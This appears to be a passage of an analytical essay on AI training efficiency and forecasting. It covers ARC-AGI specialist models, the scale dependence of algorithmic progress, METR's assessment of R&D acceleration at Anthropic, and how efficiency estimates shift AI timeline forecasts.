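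The model solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Its paper won first place among the papers in the *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) competition. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which could have done at most about 10²¹ operations in that time. That is less than a three-thousandth of the operations used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

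In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported a much higher score in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*. Its transformer, which has 75 million parameters, solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one H100, enough for at most 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ARC-AGI-2 the model solved about 17%, and eight such models combined solved about 22%.

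Both designs contain much human knowledge about the puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by changing the colours and by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids, which builds in the knowledge that such changes usually leave the rule intact. The final answer is the most common one across the variants. Cognizant used similar variants and gave every cell coordinates for its row, column and grid. Its system also discards answers that break a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and ranks the rest by the probability the model assigns them across several views of the puzzle.

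The specialists also train on the example pairs from the puzzles they will be tested on, though not on the answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that recursive models do not receive these examples again when they answer. The Tiny Recursive Model therefore cannot solve a new puzzle without more training, whereas a general model can read the examples and try at once. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for a 150-million-parameter model whose listed public training sources do not include the evaluation puzzles. The model uses less than a second of chip time per puzzle, which may partly explain its lower score. Some of the paper's co-authors carried out the audit that reproduced the score.

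Frontier models have moved well ahead on both tests. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, has verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February 2026, Google reported about 77% for the same model on ARC-AGI-2, more than four times Cognizant's single-model score. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation puzzles, 120 semi-private and 120 private. ARC Prize verifies frontier models on the semi-private set, but specialists usually report scores on the public one. Designers can study the public puzzles and tune their systems to them, so the true gap is probably at least as large as the reported one.

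Grok 4, a general model from xAI that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 66.7% and 16.0% in 2025, so the fall from 76% to 17% does not by itself show that Cognizant's model is unusually narrow. On these puzzles, a model trained in an afternoon roughly matched a frontier model from the year before. But Grok 4 could also write essays and programs, while a model with a vocabulary of ten colours and four markers can only fill in grids. A specialised model can even fail on a different kind of puzzle. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best at Sudoku scored zero on mazes, and solving them required a different type of layer.

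### One multiplier across many subjects

General-purpose models can also be much more efficient in some subjects than in others. Magic claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. It calculates that the factor is 120 on computer science papers, 48 on engineering, 29 on physics and 21 on mathematics.

Magic also fitted scaling laws to tests in 167 domains and compared its recipe with the best open model on each test. In software engineering and AI research, Magic's recipe would need much less compute than the best open model used, but in local news, world knowledge and law it would need more. This fits the company's choice to favour training data on programming and AI research.

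Whether a recipe looks efficient can depend on the choice of tests. If its efficiency factor is 50 on programming and 0.5 on local news, the geometric average is about 32 over nine programming tests and one news test, but about 0.8 over one programming test and nine news tests. Microsoft's phi models involve a similar trade-off, as they are strong at mathematics but weak on minor facts.

Developers of the largest models choose targets too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found clear acceleration in three, which it linked to reasoning models. These were Epoch's general index, an index of maths tests, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time they take a skilled person. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems and allows five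 attempts at working code without outside tools.

Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hard and a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up. The evidence from WeirdML is limited because Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. But if the warning is right, efficiency estimates that rely on the same tests may also be too high for other kinds of work.

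### When narrow ability is enough

Someone who needs a model for only one ability may not care about its others. VibeThinker could be an excellent choice for solving contest-style maths problems on a cheap computer, and its weak recall matters less if the user also gives it a search engine. The substitution claim is true for that purpose even if the model does badly at law.

Most jobs are harder to separate in this way. A programmer may need to remember an obscure library, interpret a vague request and use several tools before writing the kind of short function that VibeThinker handles well. Specialist models also take human effort to design. Cognizant's four hours of chip time don't include the researchers' work on coordinates, checks and ranking, much of which they would have to repeat for a different problem. A general model costs far more to train, but its developer can spread the cost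 over thousands of uses.

Some risks may need only narrow ability too. A model that finds and exploits software flaws needs little knowledge of unrelated subjects, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked, which makes the task well suited to reinforcement learning. This strengthens Hooker's objection to compute thresholds, because a dangerous specialist might be trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But breaking into a real system differs greatly from solving LeetCode problems, because it takes many steps and detailed knowledge of particular software. VibeThinker's results make a dangerous specialist trained on modest compute more plausible, but they don't show that anyone can build one. They are much weaker evidence about risks that depend on broad competence, such as a model that could run a research laboratory without human help.

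## Whether efficiency gains depend on large compute

If compute stopped growing, developers could keep improving their models only through better methods and data. Those gains might still depend on large compute. Some methods save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, and researchers usually need to run experiments, which also use compute, to find new methods.

### Taking a modern model apart

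The rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* compounds to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over about a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They built a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

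| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67x |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05x |

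They also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. If the savings from the individual components and from replacing the LSTM multiplied together, the modern model would need 21.7 times less compute than the old one, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

Four of the newer components should together have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but they reduced it by a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 by another way of comparing the runs. Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by arguing that removing one component from a system designed around it does more damage than the component was worth. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

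Other studies estimate gains of about 2x from mixture-of-experts layers, 3x from better text and 1.6x from better tokenisers. Including these brings the total to 76x, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000x.

### An advantage that grows with compute

One possible explanation is that some inventions save much more compute in large runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They subtracted the loss that no model can remove and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss fell as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for a modern one.

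These exponents look similar, but the difference accumulates. To match an older Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to:

C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The researchers estimate this advantage at about 77x at 2017 compute levels. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1x a year after that, so by 2023 the advantage would have grown about 16-fold even if nobody had improved either design. The two Transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same exponent, so the components invented after 2017 reduce compute by about the same factor in small runs as in large ones.

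The Chinchilla rule is the other change whose benefit depends on scale. Developers who followed the earlier rule made their models too large for the amount of training text, which wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. By the paper's formula, correcting this mistake cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. This assumes that developers followed the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models.

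The table combines these gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the earlier rule | 352x |
| From the earlier rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x |
| Changes that do not depend on scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

Because the gains multiply, credit is best divided by logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent changes 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements could explain the gap, as could an error in the exponents. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together improve efficiency by only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large compute budgets have therefore gained far more from the same published inventions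 than those with small ones.

### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but changing nothing else. Compared with an LSTM, the models become about 63% more efficient each year, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary dense Transformer, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is zero. Gundlach and colleagues use the term "reference dependence" for the way measured improvement depends on the baseline.

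The choice of baseline matters for the independence claim because only the Transformer baseline is useful to a developer whose compute has stopped growing. Such a developer already has Transformers and wants to know how much next year's methods will improve on them with the same compute. A historical rate of progress that includes the widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs overstates that improvement, possibly by a great deal.

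However, the zero comes from the example's setup, which assumes a fixed 2x gain that the researchers took from other studies. It isn't an estimate of recent progress. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B are both Transformers, for instance, so the decline of the LSTM cannot explain why V3 did better with about half the compute.

### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, assuming 40 tokens for each of its 29 million parameters. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher, so the researchers had to extrapolate their fitted lines that far. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

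The LSTM might also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might improve faster as it grows, which would reduce the Transformer's apparent advantage. However, their figure for 2017 is close to earlier estimates of 20x to 60x, and a study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better. Their figure for 2023 has no similar check, since hardly anyone was training large LSTMs then.

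The reconstruction leaves out improvements in data, which probably makes scale look more important than it is. Patel and Han found that better text saved more compute than better methods did in small runs, and the advantage of filtering seems to shrink as compute grows. Including data would therefore give more credit to gains that small developers can get.

The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and the recent, much sparser mixtures of experts. Both could depend on scale even more. The researchers suggest that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may help more in large runs, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning needed a base model that could already solve some of the training problems.

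### Measuring more often

Tom Davidson, first author of the 2023 survey of post-training gains, thinks scale dependence changes the outlook only a little. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a future in which AI systems do the research and improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. In many models of this process, the result depends on one ratio:

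r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. If it is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh these productivity gains and progress slows.

Davidson agrees that scale dependence inflates the numerator. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1x more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x more efficient at 10²⁵. If developers invent it and then scale up, a historical estimate counts the full 4x gain, most of which they would never have seen with fixed compute.

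But he guesses that AI companies compare each new recipe with a recent one, so compute has little time to grow. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model. The measured gain is about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company can use the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

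Even in this example, the correction would lower r by about a quarter, because a gain of 2.5x is about three-quarters of 3.3x in logarithms. That could push an estimate just above 1 below it. Measuring every few months would reduce the bias further. Still, the numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the comparison, which would be the most direct evidence available on the independence claim.

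Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published a few months earlier, takes a similar view. It treats scale dependence as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress, and says it could support either side of the argument about an intelligence explosion.

But better measurement does not help a developer with few chips discover such methods, and some of these methods may even make small models worse.

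### The experiments behind past inventions

The Transformer took little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the original paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek used about 80,000 times as much to pre-train V3. Researchers can therefore discover a method with little compute, even if showing its full value takes far more.

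Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these nine carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. The experiments can still require a lot of hardware. Those for ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

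The compute behind each of the remaining innovations grew by 2.53x a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, since operations per dollar rose by about 1.3x a year. Good ideas may have become harder to find, or researchers may have used more compute because they had more.

Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The independence claim assumes a much milder restriction, because laboratories would keep all the chips they have today. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation that needs significant compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is 10 to 100 times less than training a frontier model took in 2025. The leading laboratories could run many such experiments with their current chips.

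However, a count of innovations gives a 1.05x gain the same weight as a 352x gain. Researchers could have invented the Transformer with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, but DeepMind's run to confirm the Chinchilla rule took far more.

The estimates also leave out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale. DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training, for example, would have taken about 6,000 times as much compute as the experiments behind the Transformer. However, researchers with less compute would plan more carefully and stop weak experiments sooner, so the compute used in the past overstates what was strictly needed. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

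### Replacing experiments with researchers

A lab short of compute can hire more researchers to choose experiments carefully and learn more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well this works.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory increases its research compute per employee by σ%. A σ above 1 means researchers can largely make up for missing compute. A σ below 1 means neither can easily replace the other, so adding researchers to a fixed supply of chips eventually achieves very little.

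In the first version of the model, research depends on the total amount of research compute. Because compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and laboratories had bought far more of it per employee, the estimate of σ was 2.58. In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near frontier size, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, adding researchers is useless without also running more experiments near frontier size.

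So the same data imply either that researchers can easily replace compute or that they cannot replace it at all, depending on the model. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the second model, which is supposed to test how much those experiments matter. They warn that the model's result could be badly wrong for this reason. Their ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

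Even the pessimistic version would not stop progress if compute stopped growing, because the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. Diminishing returns are a bigger threat. In the model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at this proportional rate:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × (research effort)^λ

Here θ and λ are constants that set how productive research is. If φ is below 1, which Whitfill and Wu think likely, each improvement makes the next one of the same proportion harder to find. Suppose φ is 0 and efficiency triples in the first year, from 1 to 3. The same research effort adds another 2 in the second year, taking efficiency from 3 to 5, a gain of only about 1.7x. To keep tripling efficiency, the laboratory would need much more research effort, and with fixed compute that would have to come from people or AI systems. Which value of σ is right would then matter a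 great deal.

### Small tests and large models

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence about progress on fixed hardware, since all competitors use eight H100s, the same number as in one of Barnett's caps. Gundlach's rate of 1.6x a year would compound to about tenfold in five years. Competitors can borrow ideas that others found with more compute, so the contest does not show what they would have discovered on their own.

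The savings may not carry over to large models either. Magic describes the speedruns as a quick way to evaluate ideas, but found that "many things that improve tiny models don't improve big models". It also found that it could remove some features common to most language models without harming its large models. These are the company's impressions, unsupported by published experiments, but they are consistent with the worry that small tests can mislead researchers in both directions.

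A developer can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes. Magic trained its recipe at roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the three smaller runs together took only about 11% as much compute as the largest. That is little extra compute for testing one finished recipe, but Magic says its gain came from tens of separate changes, and testing ten changes one at a time at a tenth of full size takes as much compute as the final run.

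A lack of compute also limits independent research on scale dependence. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an earlier attempt to separate methods that depend on compute from those that do not, tested one form of attention but left out a full mixture of experts because the researchers lacked the compute. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's estimates for mixtures of experts. Large AI companies can run these tests properly, but they have little reason to publish the results.

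### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

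METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be from 1.3x to 3x. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

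Other choices in the analysis change the result considerably. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x, and 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

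The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have kept growing at the old rate, however. If so, it would have contributed part of the progress, and the finding cannot show what would have happened without that growth.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better recipes supplied a little over half of the frontier's progress. If Anthropic started from the same split and the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from recipes would have to grow to about 2.7 times its old size for total progress to reach 1.9 times its old rate. With METR's lower figure of 1.4x, it would have to grow to about 1.7 times its old size. These figures are rough, because the two indexes are different and nobody outside Anthropic knows its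 real split, but either would mean that recipes were improving faster than before.

METR guesses that AI produced around 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. This gives hope that AI labour can overcome diminishing returns, but AI assistants also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. METR's statement covers only training compute, so Anthropic may have sped up its research partly by using many more chips for AI researchers and experiments.

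There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also rests partly on newer models that Anthropic has not released, which Infobae says is why it is higher than the 1.7x acceleration given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Employees reported that the best internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

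METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in this conclusion. The evidence for it would be especially useful for judging whether efficiency gains depend on large compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a road map. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he acknowledged that they make it harder for others to check METR's work.

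## What the surprises imply for forecasts built on compute

Companies keep the best evidence about efficiency private, but anyone who forecasts AI ability from compute still has to choose a yearly rate for it. The usual method is to pick an ability, estimate how much effective compute a model would need to have it, and calculate when developers will get there:

years to target = ln(effective compute needed / effective compute today) / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly efficiency gain)

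A surprising model can change estimates of the efficiency gain in this formula, or of the effective compute available today, or neither. The efficiency gain deserves particular care, because setting it too low caused most of the error in one of the best-known AI forecasts.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI with as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she started with how much computation the human brain does, then estimated how much compute the methods of the time would need to train a neural network that does as much.

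Nobody knew how to make that second estimate, so Cotra took a weighted average of several "anchors". One counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Others assumed a network comparable to one human brain, but differed in whether the AI had to plan over seconds or years. She then projected the price of computing, the amount developers would spend, and the efficiency gain. Her median date was around 2050.

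Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra was close on price and spending but far too low on efficiency. Alexander relies on John Crox's comparison of her figures, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Developers used 3.6x more compute each year and became 3.0x more efficient at using it.

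Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by only about 30% a year. If the rest of her 3.6x came from compute, she expected compute to grow about 2.8x a year. On a log scale, the efficiency assumption then accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error. Over ten years, growth of 1.3x a year compounds to 14x, and growth of 3x a year compounds to 59,000x.

Cotra said she spent the least time on this part of her report. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this rate for her forecast, partly because researchers can work directly on a well-defined test of image recognition, whereas nobody could measure progress towards transformative AI.

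Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target and researchers had already made the simple improvements to it, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Training data probably matters too. Hernandez and Brown's networks all learned from the same collection of images, so their rate excludes any gain from better data. That rate is close to Gundlach's 1.6x a year for language models with data held fixed.

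When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar shift. Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x. The new date agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but that doesn't confirm the method, because nobody will know for years whether a brain is a good guide to the compute required.

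Some critics had seen that the efficiency forecast was weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that it rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, objected that Cotra used single values for efficiency and price where she should have used ranges that change over time. That made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. More fundamentally, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected a new approach to AI that no efficiency rate could describe. Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared so far, and he treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the trend.

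### Forecasts anchored to current models

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts with effective compute, but it measures something that current models do and extrapolates the trend instead of taking its target from biology. It estimates how much additional effective compute would bring that trend to a milestone. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

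At first the forecasters used only METR's time horizon to set this target. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data had persuaded them that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

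In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two methods. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

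In the simplest version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. With an uplift of 1.2 today, near the top of the range in a METR study, it arrives about a year later. With an uplift of 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported, it arrives in September 2027.

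The third method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure but risky to extrapolate. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calculates that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal today's world GDP in early 2028. The AI Futures forecasters therefore assume slower growth of 5x to 7x a year.

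Wiblin has doubts about the time horizon too. METR's tasks are mostly clearly specified programming problems, and it times people who have never seen the code. An employee who knew the code might sometimes need a tenth of the time. A model also never completes about a third of the tasks at the length where it succeeds half the time.

Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But the methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because he chose the parameters for each and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without government intervention.

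Strong models trained on surprisingly little compute have little effect on these forecasts as long as the trends continue, because any measure of what the best models can do already includes the effect of better methods. The split between compute and efficiency matters when one of them stops following its trend, but it is hard to estimate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists measuring algorithmic progress as one of its two key uncertainties. It projects an efficiency gain by 2035 of anywhere from a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold.

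### What different rates do to the date

Suppose some ability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. The table applies the formula to several illustrative combinations of rates. The 5x rate is close to the recent growth of the largest training runs, 3x and 10x are two well-known estimates of efficiency gains, and 1.2x is a guess at how low those gains might fall without more compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Years to 1,000 times today's effective compute |
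|---|---|---|
| 5x | None | 4.3 |
| 5x | 3x | 2.6 |
| 5x | 10x | 1.8 |
| None | 10x | 3.0 |
| None | 3x | 6.3 |
| None | 1.2x | 38 |

While compute grows quickly, assuming that efficiency improves 10x a year rather than 3x changes the forecast date by less than a year. If compute stops growing, the same choice changes the date by more than three years, and assuming 1.2x instead of 3x delays it by more than thirty. Two forecasters can therefore disagree greatly about efficiency and still publish similar dates if both expect chip purchases to keep compute growing quickly.

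### What one surprising model should change

Suppose a forecaster expects 5x from compute and 3x from efficiency, which puts the target 2.6 years away. A developer then announces a model that performs as well as the trend predicts for a model trained with five times as much compute. At least three explanations are possible, and each has a different effect on the forecast date.

The model may reflect a one-off jump, such as a new architecture that every developer can copy. In that case, everyone's effective compute is five times higher than the forecaster thought, and later progress continues at the old rate. The growth still needed to reach the target falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 200, which puts the target 2.0 years away.

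The forecaster may instead have used too low a rate. If developers can find an extra fivefold gain like this every two years, efficiency grows about 6.7x a year and the target is 1.5 years away. That is only half a year sooner than with a jump. If compute had stopped growing, the target would be 4.8 years away with the jump and 2.8 years away with the higher rate.

The third possibility is that the compute estimate is wrong. If the developer used five times more compute than outsiders estimated, the model was on trend and the forecast stays at 2.6 years. The forecast should also stay roughly the same if the saving came from distillation, which helps followers more than leaders.

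One model usually cannot settle which explanation is right, so it should move a forecast only a little. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is a gain of 3x a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 1.5x and 6x, and a new model appears to show a gain of 10x over one year. Laboratories differ in skill and compute estimates are poor, so a single comparison could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the new evidence gets a weight of about 16%. The best guess then rises to only 3.6x, and the forecast date moves two months earlier.

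DeepSeek-V3 shows that the right response also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. It came 21 months after GPT-4 and used a sixth of the training compute. That is roughly in line with efficiency improving 3x a year, so a forecaster who assumed that rate had no reason to change it. Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year implied only a 1.6-fold reduction, so for a forecaster using it, V3 was one more sign that the rate was too low. Epoch AI makes a similar point about R1, whose quick arrival after o1 is less surprising if efficiency improves several-fold each year, particularly if DeepSeek used distillation.

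Evidence from several developers deserves more weight than one comparison. If rivals soon match the new model's efficiency and then improve no faster than before, its gain was probably a one-time jump. If different companies keep achieving savings of the same size, the forecast assumed too low a rate of efficiency improvement.

### If compute growth slows

The formula treats compute and efficiency as separate, so its dates are probably too early if compute growth slows. Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will expand in steps and check the returns before each one. Larger projects also take longer to complete. Compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, by about 1.4x a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine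 months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If compute were growing 5x a year, it would grow only about 3.6x a year once runs stopped getting longer.

Compute spending showed little sign of slowing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. However, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Companies whose compute grows faster than the world's supply must be taking a growing share of it, and they cannot do that forever.

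Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves through experiments that use compute. Ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, so a steady yearly gain requires a growing number of experiments. In the long run:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

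Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the horizon's growth rate.

In the earlier illustration, halving compute growth of 5x a year on a logarithmic scale reduces it to about 2.2x. If efficiency still improved 3x a year, the target of 1,000 times would be 3.6 years away. But in this model the efficiency gain also halves, to about 1.7x, so the target is 5.1 years away, twice as long as before the slowdown.

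Under the model, if compute stops growing, efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller proportion each year. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, a fixed research effort tripled efficiency in the first year and then added the same absolute amount every year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take about 500 years. This is an extreme case because it leaves out AI systems that could increase the research effort, but it shows how misleading it could be to assume that efficiency triples every year.

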